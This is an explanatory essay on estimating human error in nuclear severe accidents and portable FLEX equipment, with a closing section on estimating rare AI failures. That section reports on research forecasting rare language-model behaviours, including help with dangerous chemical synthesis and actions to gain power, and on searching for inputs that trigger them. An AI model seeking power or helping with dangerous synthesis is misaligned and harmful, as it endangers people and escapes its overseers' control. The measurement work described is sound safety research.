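| Start recirculating the containment's dousing water after two failed actions | 0.2 | 0.11 |

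The estimates agree to within about a factor of two. This is some evidence that two groups of analysts can read the same documents and rank the actions in the same order. The agreement is little evidence of accuracy, because neither column contains an observed failure.

The values in the SPAR-H column are also lower than they would be under the advice. The first action comes from the severe accident guidelines, but St. Germain and colleagues rated its complexity as normal. Rating it as moderately complex for both diagnosis and action would have doubled the estimate to 0.008.

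The third estimate does not account for the two earlier failures. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011) that one human failure makes the next more likely if both result from the same misunderstanding of the situation. They regard such dependence as the exception in ordinary accidents, but the causes they list include missing feedback, misleading feedback and operators not believing their instruments, all of which are likely once a core is melting. If the analyst judged the dependence to be high, the THERP formula used in SPAR-H would raise the estimate from 0.11 to more than 0.5.

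This dependence is easily lost in Level 2 models because analysts merge the many accident sequences that end in core damage into a few groups with similar timing and containment loads. One group may include both a crew that understood the accident but lacked equipment and a crew that misread it from the start. The second crew is more likely to make the next decision badly too. Raganelli and Kirwan knew of no explicit model that links human errors before core damage to those after it.

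Liu and colleagues worked through a complete example, in which operators have 30 minutes to lower the reactor's pressure by opening relief valves. They need about seven minutes to decide and two to open the valves. Liu and colleagues rated stress as extreme, which multiplies both parts by 5. For the action part, they also multiplied by 5 because the SAMGs lack detailed steps, and by 0.1 because there was time to spare:

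0.01 × 5 + 0.001 × 5 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.0525

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that everyone in the emergency team is well trained. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues note that people normally have little experience of severe accidents and less training for them than for the accidents a plant was designed to withstand. If the analyst rated training and experience as "low", the multipliers would be 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action, and the error probability would rise to about 0.5.

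### When the multipliers give more than 1

Consider the decision to vent in the flooded blackout. The flood threatens the workers themselves, so stress is extreme. The team has to rely on remote readings, so the diagnosis is highly complex. The guideline offers many options with little help in choosing, so the analyst rates it "available, but poor". St. Germain and colleagues suggest these ratings for such conditions, and each has a multiplier of 5:

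0.01 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.25

No probability can exceed 1, so SPAR-H has a correction formula. If B is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers, the corrected probability is

(B × M) ÷ (B × (M − 1) + 1) = 1.25 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 0.56

The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability, which keeps the result below 1 however bad the conditions get. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99 that the team fails. Multiplying by 125 gives odds of 125 to 99, which is a probability of 125 ÷ 224, or 0.56.

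If the base probability, the three ratings and the multipliers are right, the team has a 56% chance of failing the diagnosis. Nobody has checked this figure by observing teams make the decision. The base probability comes from ordinary operations, and most of the multipliers derive from THERP. The formula ensures that the result is a valid probability, but it can't make those inputs correct for a melting core.

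The ratings may also count one problem more than once. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to penalise several conditions only if each affects performance independently, and they note that stress often comes from complexity or poor procedures. If the stress in this example results mostly from the other two conditions, the analyst should leave it out, and the probability falls to 0.25. Laumann and Rasmussen, who studied how analysts used SPAR-H in the petroleum industry, concluded that the descriptions of its conditions overlap too much and need rewriting.

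The correction can also give a worse situation a lower error probability if analysts apply it only when the uncorrected probability exceeds 1, as Whaley and colleagues instruct. Suppose the procedures are incomplete, with a multiplier of 20, and high stress and moderate complexity each contribute a factor of 2. The multipliers' product is 80, so the error probability is 0.80 and is not corrected. The venting decision has a higher product, 125, but its corrected probability is only 0.56. Applying the formula to both cases would restore the right order, giving 0.45 for the first and 0.56 for the venting decision.

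The 0.56 also covers only diagnosis. If the same three multipliers applied to the action part, its error probability would be 0.125, and the chance of failing at least one of the two would be about 0.61. That total would still exclude the possibility that the team vents when it shouldn't.

### HORAAM and the French crisis exercises

France's radiation protection and nuclear safety institute, IRSN, developed a method specifically for Level 2. Its developers watched crisis exercises at plants, at the headquarters of the utility EDF and at IRSN's own crisis centre, and then interviewed crisis experts. The resulting method, HORAAM, is a decision tree with seven factors. In order of influence, they are:

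1. time for the decision
2. quality of information and measurements
3. difficulty of the decision
4. difficulty of the action for the operator
5. conditions on site, such as radiation or smoke
6. difficulty of the overall scenario
7. involvement of the crisis organisation

For each of seven factors, the analyst chooses one of two or three settings, then follows the tree to an error probability between 0.0001 and 1. The settings allow 432 combinations, and the tree has about a hundred branches. That was far too many to estimate from exercises, so the developers asked the experts which groups of two or three settings would decide the outcome. When most experts agreed that a group of three would undoubtedly lead to success, the developers assigned its branches a probability of 0.0001, and they assigned 1 when most agreed that it would certainly lead to failure. They set the remaining probabilities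 using the experts' scores and pairs of favourable or unfavourable settings.

The lower anchor is a convention, and confirming it would take about 30,000 exercises without a failure. Experts who are sure that a team would succeed might equally have accepted 0.001, and using that value would have changed many of the other branches too.

In 2012, IRSN compared the method with what happened at Fukushima. Fauchille and colleagues concluded that the first four factors were well chosen and well ranked, but that conditions on site had too little influence in the tree. For example, workers had taken five hours to drive a fire engine from near Unit 5 to Unit 1 because of debris, and an explosion had interrupted water injection at Unit 3 for almost six hours. The researchers recommended dropping the sixth factor, which repeated others, and changing the seventh to allow for a crisis team dealing with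 several damaged reactors.

About an hour counts as a short time in normal conditions, but at Fukushima even ten hours was short because simple tasks took so long. This finding would change many estimates. For instance, the four hours in the blackout example might seem like enough time but still belong in the "short" branch.

The comparison with Fukushima was a sensible test of whether the method had left out something important. It is weaker evidence for the ranking of the factors, because almost all of them were bad at once and an analyst can't separate their effects. It provides no evidence for the probabilities.

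HORAAM and the adapted SPAR-H also differ on the effect of the crisis organisation. In HORAAM, the error probability falls slightly when the local crisis team becomes available and a little further when the national one does. St. Germain and colleagues advise analysts to rate a task as more complex once the emergency organisation is active, and the higher rating doubles the error probability. Either could be right, since new people may spot a mistake that the crew has stopped noticing, or they may lengthen every conversation and adopt the crew's mistake, as headquarters did with Fukushima's isolation condenser. Exercises could show which effect is larger, but Fauchille and colleagues report no counts of good and bad decisions from the exercises that HORAAM's developers observed.

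### MERMOS and its failure stories

EDF uses MERMOS, a method that treats the crew, its procedures and its equipment as a single system. For Level 2, EDF extended that system to include the plant and national emergency teams. *Modeling analyses and data in human reliability*, a 2010 dissertation, describes the method as a systematic search for the scenarios that could lead to each kind of failure.

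A scenario in this sense is a short account of how capable people come to fail. For instance, the team expects power to return soon, so it postpones venting, and nobody reconsiders the decision until the pressure is too high. Experts estimate a probability for each scenario, and the analyst adds the probabilities. Three separate scenarios with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 would give a total of 0.035.

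This method suits severe accidents better than a list of multipliers, because a story can include a deliberate decision that seemed right at the time. It also gives plant managers something they can act on, such as a rule that the team must review its decision every half hour. But the total probability leaves out any story the experts didn't think of, and the probabilities are still their judgments. *Little stories to explain human reliability assessment* (Pesme, Le Bot and Meyer, 2007) concedes that the method is "not easy to understand". Boring and colleagues say that using it for Level 2 takes a lot of work, because crisis managers have to take part.

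An international group of specialists compared twelve methods, not including HORAAM, in *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), a review for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They judged that only MERMOS and ATHEANA, an American method, could in principle support a full analysis of actions under the SAMGs, covering both how people might fail and how often. In their view, the drawbacks were less structure and numbers that depend largely on expert judgment.

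### DORRET and NARA

In the mid-1990s, a British research project called DORRET looked at how people recover from situations that get worse over many hours. Most methods at the time covered periods from 30 seconds to two or three hours. Accidents in Britain's gas-cooled reactors can take up to a day to develop, which gives people more time to correct mistakes but also takes them further from their procedures.

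The DORRET team found 78 relevant incidents among more than 5,400, or about 1.4 percent. That figure shows how rare useful cases are, but it isn't an error rate, because incident records leave out most successes.

With help from a group of experts, the team proposed six stages of recovery. People must recognise that they need to act, identify their options, understand how complicated those options are and what they would lead to, and reach a decision with whatever support is available. The organisation must then be able to carry it out, and someone must check whether it worked, which leads back to the first stage. Raganelli and Kirwan add a lesson from Fukushima, where attention apparently stayed on the reactors and less went to the spent fuel pools. A team can handle one threat well and still fail to recognise that it needs to act on another.

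The six stages are a good checklist, but they don't provide a probability. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage assumes that the team gets only one try, but the final check is meant to give it another. If each stage had a 95 percent chance of success, multiplying would give the whole recovery about a 74 percent chance, without counting a second try.

NARA, the British method that EDF Energy uses, includes some of this work in a module for events that last between 2 and 24 hours. The module covers five factors: information, the characteristics of the scenario, guidance, stress and teams. For example, guidance includes how well one shift briefs the next if the event lasts more than six hours, and stress includes the burden of coping with deaths or the fear of making things worse. The analyst uses these factors to adjust NARA's error probability. Raganelli and Kirwan list the factors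 without their numerical values and note that the module was not developed specifically for Level 2.

### Whether anyone is an expert

Kirwan led the 2004 paper that presented NARA, so the doubts he and Raganelli raise come from inside the field. Nearly all Level 2 estimates rely on expert judgment, but Kirwan and Raganelli argue that only people who have lived through severe accident conditions have real expertise in them, and almost nobody has. Analysts therefore collect engineering judgment "or even opinion", and two groups of experts may give very different answers.

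The FLEX panel supports the last point. Its members' central estimates for declaring an extended blackout in the flood ranged from 0.01 to 0.8, even though that decision comes before core damage, when the guidance is clearer.

Raganelli and Kirwan also doubt that existing multipliers account for how a severe accident affects people. Most methods derived their stress factor from time pressure and workload. The stress of making an irreversible decision that may kill someone is different, and realistic exercises have shown that it can temporarily impair judgment and delay action. The staff at Fukushima, however, took risks and improvised, so a model in which extreme stress makes people useless would also be wrong.

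Requiring experts to have experienced a severe accident excludes people with useful knowledge. Someone who has never seen a core melt may still know how long a valve takes to open by hand, or how a crisis team behaves at four in the morning, and an analyst can build part of an estimate from such knowledge. Experiencing an accident is also not enough to make someone an expert on error rates. An operator who was at Fukushima has seen one accident, which teaches very little about how often teams fail. People learn to give good probabilities from repeated feedback, and severe accidents are too rare to provide it.

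Raganelli and Kirwan give a tentative "yes" to the question of whether human reliability in Level 2 can be quantified. They say analysts can "have a go" with THERP, NARA, ATHEANA, MERMOS and similar tools, as long as they admit that they are largely making educated guesses. They argue that the field lacks a valid psychological model of how operators behave in severe accidents.

Method developers are more confident. St. Germain and colleagues concluded that SPAR-H can be used for Level 2 analysis, and Liu and colleagues called their own application successful. But both papers show that an analyst can fill in the worksheet and get a plausible number, and nobody disputed that. Boring and colleagues make the better argument that risk assessments already cover severe accidents, so analysts have to use the methods they have until someone does the research. A utility is also likely to apply a familiar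 method more consistently than a new one. Leaving the human actions out wouldn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to assuming that people always fail or always succeed.

St. Germain and colleagues also suggest using the estimates to find problems worth fixing, which requires less accuracy. A plant has found such a problem if one poor rating, such as a poor rating for missing instruments, accounts for much of the calculated chance of a large release. That conclusion can hold even if the error probability is wrong by a factor of five, provided that the ratings describe the plant correctly.

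International guidance has been cautious. A European project with 21 partner organisations produced a handbook for Level 2 studies. Raimond, Pichereau and colleagues (2013), in *Best-Practices Guidelines for L2PSA Development and Applications*, describe it as a set of "acceptable existing solutions" rather than a step-by-step procedure. They allow engineering judgment in simpler studies but treat justifying it as a key issue. The partners did most of the work before Fukushima, and the first version left out external events such as floods. The OECD-NEA reviewers thought analysts might need more experience with Level 2 before any method could offer firmer guidance on the numbers.

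The International Atomic Energy Agency has since revised its own safety guide, *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025). It also published *Experience in the Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025), a summary of a technical meeting on the subject.

### What exercises could measure

Crisis exercises could provide better evidence, but the published accounts contain few measurements. HORAAM's developers used their exercises to choose the method's factors. Raganelli and Kirwan report that some organisations have put operators through simulated accidents well beyond the normal limits, and that the operators found this hard but rewarding and gained confidence, though confidence doesn't measure how well they decided. St. Germain and colleagues say that emergency drills usually consist of walk-throughs and simulation, without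 anyone operating the plant or installing equipment.

The OECD-NEA reviewers found that almost none of the methods had been thoroughly studied to see whether different teams of analysts would get the same result. They also expected data on how operators assess a situation and decide what to do to remain hard to collect in the near term.

Researchers could collect some performance data without settling what the right decision is. In an exercise, they could give twenty technical support teams the same failing instruments and record how long each team takes to reach a decision, whether it notices a false reading, and whether it reconsiders when conditions change. Even if all twenty noticed the false reading, the true chance of missing it could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That result would still cast doubt on an estimate of 0.56 for the same task under the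 same conditions.

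## How regulators use a poorly known probability

Regulators have to act long before anyone collects the missing performance data. When a plant asks to change its licence or an inspector finds a failed generator, they have to decide how much the portable equipment reduces risk. Estimates of how often crews would fail can differ by a factor of ten or more. The NRC's expert panel put the chance of failing to declare an extended blackout at 0.19 or higher, while the agency used 0.01 for the Duane Arnold windstorm. Estimates that far apart are often still usable, because both values can lead to the same decision. An analyst can check this by working through the decision with each value.

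### One plant and three estimates

Suppose blackouts that need FLEX occur at one plant at a rate of 10 per million years, and the core is damaged whenever FLEX fails. If FLEX fails with a probability of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, the core damage frequency from these blackouts is 0.1, 1 or 5 per million years.

The NRC judges licence changes by their effect on risk under its Regulatory Guide 1.174. It treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 per million years as very small and will normally consider the change. It will consider an increase of 1 to 10 per million years if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 100 per million years. It normally won't consider a larger increase. The table applies these limits to two changes, with all frequencies per million years.

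| Probability that FLEX fails | Core damage frequency now | Increase if the plant removes FLEX | Increase if blackouts rise from 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 (no credit) | 10 | 0 | 30 |

For removing the equipment, the first three rows all fall in the middle band. An analyst who trusts the crew and one who expects it to fail half the time would give the same answer, so they don't need to agree on the probability.

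An optimist and a pessimist about human error would disagree about removing FLEX equipment if blackouts occurred at 15 per million years. Removal would raise the calculated risk by about 14.9 per million years at a failure probability of 0.01, which is over the limit, but by only 7.5 at 0.5, so the pessimist would accept it. Losing a pump matters less if the crew probably couldn't use it. If the analysis gave the equipment no credit, removing every pump and generator would add no calculated risk. An assumption that is cautious for judging whether a plant is safe enough can therefore understate the risk of removing equipment.

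The last column might describe a plant that wants to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer and relies on FLEX to compensate. The increase is very small with the estimate of 0.01, acceptable with conditions at 0.1, and too large at 0.5.

An analyst could also enter a range instead of one value. If the three probabilities were equally credible, their mean would be about 0.20 and the mean increase would be 6.1 per million years, which is in the middle band. But the 0.5 estimate accounts for more than four-fifths of the mean, and there is a one in three chance that the true increase is 15 per million years.

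An operating plant can't simply give up FLEX, because section 50.155 requires it to have the strategies. NRC guidance also describes risk figures as one element of a decision that may rest on qualitative factors too, so the thresholds alone don't settle the matter.

### Three tiers of credit

In 2016, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) published NEI 16-06, which gives guidance on getting credit for mitigating strategies such as FLEX. The guidance has three tiers. In the lowest, a plant makes a qualitative case that its crew could use the equipment. In the middle tier, an analyst runs rough numbers through a short decision tree. In the highest, the plant adds the equipment and the human actions to its full risk model.

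A draft decision tree in the industry's white papers on crediting FLEX started from a human error probability of 0.1 and doubled it in adverse conditions. It allowed separately for equipment failure, with a probability of 0.01 if the plant had a spare set and 0.1 if it didn't. The NRC's *PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) objected that the human error probability was "not supported by any analyses or data".

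The reviewers thought a single, arguably conservative value might be good enough for judging an inspection finding, or for deciding whether a plant may briefly depart from its licence conditions. For a permanent licence change, they wanted a full human reliability analysis that met the industry standard. The distinction makes sense because an analyst can look up the weather for the days an inspection finding covers, but a permanent change has to hold through future storms.

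The reviewers' best criticism also concerned weather. The white paper assumed average conditions because extreme heat or cold was unlikely to occur just when the plant needed FLEX. That is reasonable if a fault inside the plant causes the blackout, but if a storm causes it, the crew will almost certainly be working in the storm. The reviewers added that doubling the error probability might not be enough, because bad conditions also slow the work and may make it impossible to finish in time.

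They also questioned the claim that the equipment figures were conservative, and later data supported their doubts. Degonish's failure rates imply that a portable diesel generator has about a 25 percent chance of failing to start or to run for 24 hours. If two generators fail independently, both would fail about 6 percent of the time, which is six times the white paper's figure for a plant with a spare.

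In another set of comments, the NRC staff noted that industry seemed to regard time as the main influence on operators, and suggested that complexity, training and procedures were arguably more important. They also wanted to give no credit for setting up equipment in advance when judging an inspection finding, because a crew that doesn't know its generator is broken has no reason to set up another one.

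The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) lists a workshop on the white papers that March, and NEI 16-06 followed later in the year. In a memorandum of May 2017, the staff assessed the finished guidance for use in licence changes. They accepted that plants could model FLEX, but judged that existing methods did not cover some of the human actions, such as clearing debris, transporting equipment, laying hoses and cables, and long jobs that several teams carry out in different places. Until better guidance existed, plants were to submit their error probabilities and assumptions for such actions to the NRC for review.

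The staff updated the assessment in May 2022. By then plants had EPRI's 2018 guidance on the human actions and more test results for the machines. EPRI was already collecting test results in 2017, but in November of that year Presley reported that it was too early to calculate generic failure rates from them. Plants had gained less evidence about the people connecting the generators than about the generators themselves, because the guidance on human actions still relied largely on THERP and other existing methods.

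Credit for FLEX was given before the update, but with conditions. In *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, Montecalvo (2020) told an industry meeting that "Credit for FLEX has been provided." In an audit for a licence change at the Harris plant in North Carolina, the NRC asked to see the records behind any FLEX error probabilities in the model. Cooper and Franklin concluded that a plant using FLEX equipment in more ordinary accidents should get no credit unless its emergency procedures give strong, unambiguous instructions to use it.

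### When several actions fail together

Many risk models include several ways for the crew to save the core, so the estimate depends on the probability that all of them fail. Suppose a crew can restart a failed emergency generator, connect a portable one or draw power from another part of the plant, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three attempts fail is one in a million.

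They probably aren't independent. A supervisor who wrongly expects the grid to return soon may start all three too late. THERP has formulas for this. If the second failure depends moderately on the first, its probability rises from 0.01 to (1 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 7, or about 0.15. If the third depends strongly on the second, its probability rises to (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 0.51. The chance that all three fail is then

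0.01 × 0.15 × 0.51 ≈ 0.00076

That is about 760 times the independent estimate, although no single action has become harder.

Because analysts can miss such connections, many set a minimum for the joint probability, commonly 0.00001 or 0.000001, and use it whenever multiplication gives a lower number. They reason that once a calculated probability falls to one in a million, the most likely cause of failure is probably something outside the model, such as the wrong breaker setting on every generator at River Bend.

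A minimum of 0.00001 would raise the independent estimate tenfold, but the estimate with dependence would still be 76 times higher. So a minimum can't replace an analysis of what the actions have in common. Applying it everywhere also hides improvements. If a plant halves its error probabilities through better training, the estimate for any combination already at the minimum stays the same.

Analysts disagree about where to set the minimum and when to use it, and the choice affects real cases. In a letter about an inspection finding at Nine Mile Point in New York, the NRC said it wanted more information on points including its limit on combined error probabilities.

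Software can also discard a combination before anyone checks it for dependence. To keep a model manageable, analysts set the program to ignore accident sequences below a chosen frequency. According to *Response to Request for Additional Information*, reviewers at the Clinton plant in Illinois found that this cutoff could hide important combinations of human failures. The cutoff for core damage was 5 per billion years. In the example above, with 10 blackouts per million years, treating the failures as independent gives a frequency of 0.01 per billion years, so the program would drop the combination. Accounting for dependence raises the estimate to about 7.6 per billion years, which is above the cutoff, so the program would keep it.

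### A dead generator at Clinton

In May 2018 the Clinton nuclear plant was shut down for refuelling. After maintenance on one of the emergency diesel generators, workers left two valves closed, which cut off the compressed air that starts the engine. Nobody noticed, and staff declared the generator available. Three days later they took another generator out of service for planned work. For three and a half days neither could have started. An operator on routine rounds found the closed valves on May 17.

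The grid never failed during those days, so the NRC had to estimate what would have happened if it had. It colour-codes inspection findings by how much they add to the risk of core damage. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, White 1 to 10 in a million, and Yellow 10 to 100 in a million. A White finding can bring additional inspections.

In its letter to the plant's owner, Exelon, the NRC (2018) put the increase at 3.8 in a million, a preliminary White finding, and said human error drove the result. It assumed that the crew would try for an hour to restart the generator whose valves were closed, then declare an extended loss of AC power and turn to FLEX. If FLEX failed, the crew could still try to connect a third generator, which normally served a single emergency pump. In the most important sequence, core damage occurred after about 13 hours.

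The staff used SPAR-H for the human actions. They gave the crew a 0.25 chance of failing to restore power with FLEX, while Exelon proposed 0.1. They then changed the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the NRC's estimate | Added risk, in a million | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | White |
| Failure to restore power with FLEX falls from 0.25 to 0.1 | 2.4 | White |
| All FLEX error probabilities fall tenfold | 0.067 | Green |
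| All FLEX error probabilities double | 29 | Yellow |
| Failure to restart the generator rises to 0.88 | 17 | Yellow |
| Failure to restart the generator falls to 0.005 | 0.10 | Green |
| Failure to start a steam-driven pump falls from 0.75 to 0.1 | 3.7 | White |

Using 0.25 or 0.1 made no difference to the colour, but doubling all the FLEX error probabilities together raised the result more than sevenfold. This suggests that the probabilities of several FLEX failures are multiplied together in the same accident sequences. If the same weakness in training affects every FLEX action, the estimates will all be wrong in the same direction, so changing them together is a more realistic test than changing one alone.

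The probability of failing to restart the generator mattered just as much. Records of past recoveries gave 0.88, and Exelon's value was 0.005. The NRC chose 0.202, about a quarter of the figure from the records, because closed valves are easy to open once someone finds them. (Its table prints 0.02, apparently by mistake.) The NRC gave no credit for restarting the generator after the first hour, because by then load shedding would have removed its control power, and the crew had neither procedures nor training for reversing the load shedding.

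The steam-driven pump is an example of how a high error probability can have little effect on the result. The NRC rated time, stress, complexity, training and working conditions as unfavourable. SPAR-H's multipliers for those ratings are 10, 2, 5, 3 and 10, which multiply to 3,000. Applying them to the starting probability of 0.001 gives 3, which is impossible for a probability, so the method's correction formula reduces it to 0.75. Replacing this very uncertain figure with 0.1 barely changed the result.

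The NRC also tested combined failures. It raised the probability that every method of injecting water would fail from 0.000053 to a single value of 0.001, about nineteen times as high. The added risk hardly changed, at 3.5 in a million.

The staff wrote that they had used these tests to confirm the White result, but that claim is too strong because the results ranged from Green to Yellow. The tests show that White is a reasonable middle estimate and that another competent analyst could have reached either neighbouring colour.

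Exelon contested the finding. Its evidence, listed in the NRC's *EA-18-104* (2019), included surveys of senior operators and shift managers, timed trials of restarting the generator, and 312 pages of training material on FLEX and the third generator. The trials are useful evidence of how long a restart takes. The surveys are weaker evidence because people can correctly say what they would do in a blackout when they aren't facing the confusion of a real blackout. Internal emails released with an update by Lara (2018), *Clinton Prelim White finding*, describe the submission as "voluminous" and contain a prediction that the agency would miss its 255-day target for a decision. Staff were still running sensitivity cases the following February.

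### An earthquake study at North Anna

At the North Anna plant in Virginia, the same uncertainty had little effect. The plant's owner had included FLEX in a study of earthquake risk, then recalculated the risk assuming that the equipment failed ten times as often and people failed five times as often. Virginia Electric and Power Company's *Response to March 12, 2012 Information Request* (2019) reports that core damage frequency from earthquakes rose by about 15 percent, and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity by about 3 percent. At Duane Arnold, a fivefold increase in the human error probabilities alone raised the estimated risk by 135 percent.

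The two calculations differed in scope. At Duane Arnold, the storm had already cut off the power, so the plant was close to needing FLEX. The North Anna study covered every way an earthquake might damage the core, and many of them did not involve FLEX. Before the test, each of the three main FLEX actions was a factor in only 0.5 to 1.6 percent of Unit 1's core damage risk from earthquakes.

For the equipment half of the test, the company's tables give a probability of 0.045 that the FLEX generator fails to start and 0.204 that it fails while running. These must be the values after the tenfold increase, since multiplying 0.204 by ten again would give more than 1. Degonish's records later gave nearly the same values, so the values the company had entered as a severe test were close to the industry average.

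The company also argued that the real effect should be smaller because its model left out spare generators. But spares would help much less if they shared a fault, as at River Bend, or if the crew never decided to use any of them.

### Whether to use a number at all

An analyst who enters a guess of 0.1 knows it is a guess, but later analysts may not, because they find it in a database beside values based on thousands of tests. Hunter, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, give an example from the NRC's plant models. One emergency method of cooling a pressurised water reactor is to pump in water and release it through relief valves. The models used an error probability of 0.02 for this action at every such reactor and in every accident that starts inside the plant. Hunter and colleagues analysed one case with IDHEAS-ECA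 and got 0.004, rising to about 0.02 if the crew hesitated. They warned that generic values can make a particular plant look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A generic value for FLEX deserves even less trust, because crews train for FLEX less regularly than for this cooling method.

This is a good argument against precise numbers, but it doesn't justify leaving FLEX out, since that amounts to assuming the equipment is worthless. The NRC's policy, which Montecalvo quoted, is that risk assessments should be "as realistic as practicable". Refusing credit also weakens the incentive to improve. Linthicum and Powell point to industry guidance that plants should get more safety benefit from equipment they have already bought. A plant manager who can show that an extra training session lowers the calculated risk has a better chance of getting the money for it.

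Credit for FLEX equipment can also reduce safety, because a plant can use it to justify reducing other protection. For example, the plant that wanted to keep its emergency generator out of service for longer might assume a FLEX failure probability of 0.01 when the true figure was 0.5. It would then expect to add 0.3 core damage events per million years but would actually add 15, losing more protection than the portable generator provided. People who favor credit for useful equipment tend to give this possibility too little weight.

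FLEX also provides defence in depth, the practice of keeping several layers of protection in case one fails for an unexpected reason. The calculated benefit covers only the blackouts in the model, and the NRC ordered the equipment after an accident that exceeded what planners had thought likely. A portable pump can work whether or not anyone predicted why the installed pumps stopped. This strongly supports having one even if its calculated benefit is small, but gives little support for relaxing other protections in exchange, because the value of a layer kept for surprises depends on having it in addition to the others.

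Loesch, Sallade and Robertson (2022), in *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies*, describe a new category of instructions through which the industry has tried to use portable equipment as additional defence in depth and also earn credit for it in risk models. A plant must remove the credit if the equipment becomes unavailable, which is sensible. But they also designed the category to keep more of this equipment outside the NRC's rule on monitoring maintenance. The faults at River Bend made clear that a plant should have to show it maintains a generator if its risk model relies on it.

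A regulator can still learn from the analysis when the probability is poorly known. Presley recommended treating FLEX credit like any other source of uncertainty and noted that qualitative analysis can help reduce errors. The work on Clinton showed that shedding loads could prevent the crew from restarting its own generator, and a plant can act on that finding without an agreed error probability.

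When the probability matters, readers should be able to see how much the result depends on it. The NRC did this in its Level 3 study of one plant, where it re-evaluated the risk with FLEX and newer pump seals and presented the new results beside the originals. Hunter and colleagues suggested revisiting past event assessments with revised error probabilities to see whether any decisions would have changed. As of 2023, they thought it was unclear whether the revised values would regularly make a significant difference to the NRC's assessments.

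## Estimating AI failure in situations tests do not reach

Before releasing a language model, a system that generates text and can also run commands on a computer, AI developers must similarly make a rough estimate of how likely it is to do serious harm. The worst harm may be possible only when the model can reach real money, computer systems or people, and nobody can safely recreate those conditions thousands of times to count the failures. Developers can run far more tests than nuclear plants can run drills, but both may leave out the conditions that matter.

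### The limits of software testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. A common target for software that could crash an airliner is one failure in a billion hours. By the same calculation that gave 3,000 drills, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand computers running in parallel.

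Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. Programmers can fix each fault as it appears, plot how the gaps between failures lengthen, and extrapolate the curve, but this still takes too much testing. Alternatively, several teams can write the program separately, and the system can use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, at least two fail together only about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume this independence. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

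Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an analyst starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and the software then runs for a time T without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is

T ÷ (T + t)

A program that has run for a year without a failure therefore has about an even chance of running for another year without one. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that analysts could demonstrate higher reliability by adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, but they didn't think the improvement would be enough.

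Part of this limit is looser for language models because a developer can run 3,000 short tests on a model in an afternoon. But developers also need lower failure rates, because people use the models so much. A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A drill usually shows only whether the crew succeeded. When testing a language model, an analyst can also calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if it never appears, because the model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

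In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour, and used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their tests. They found that the largest elicitation probability, p, grows with the number of queries, n, and that a plot of −log p against n is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

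In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one in a billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The value of −log p falls from 9 to 6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. If this trend continues, the chance is about one in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of a million. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries would have good reason to expect some in a large deployment.

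The forecasts held up for as many as 1,000 times more queries than the researchers had used to make them. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. These forecasts have better support than most human reliability methods have for severe accidents, because the researchers checked their predictions by counting how often the behaviours occurred.

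The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which Jones and colleagues hope is true for many kinds of risk. They considered searching directly for queries that cause the behaviour, but this can turn up queries too strange for any user to send, and can miss failures by covering the wrong queries. Extrapolation works well for a model that will answer the same kinds of questions a thousand times as often, but it can't predict a failure that depends on a situation missing from the queries.

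### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several ways to estimate how often a model would produce a rare output, without waiting for that output to appear. They used small models and precisely defined sets of inputs, such as Spanish text or strings of hexadecimal digits. For the rare outputs, they picked tokens that a model almost never produced.

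In one approach, importance sampling, the analyst searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and tests them more often than they would normally occur, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. If a kind of input appears 1,000 times as often in the test as in normal use, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. In the other approach, the analyst records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output.

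Both approaches beat a baseline that gave every output the same estimate. In one set of results, the baseline's average error score was 6.5, and the best method, a form of importance sampling, scored 2.2. The scoring rule penalises underestimates more, so a single estimate would score 2.2 if it were about five times too low or 24 times too high. The best method also varied with the input. On Spanish text, one kind of importance sampling scored 2.1 and another scored 4.3, but on hexadecimal digits the first scored 3.7 and the second 2.2.

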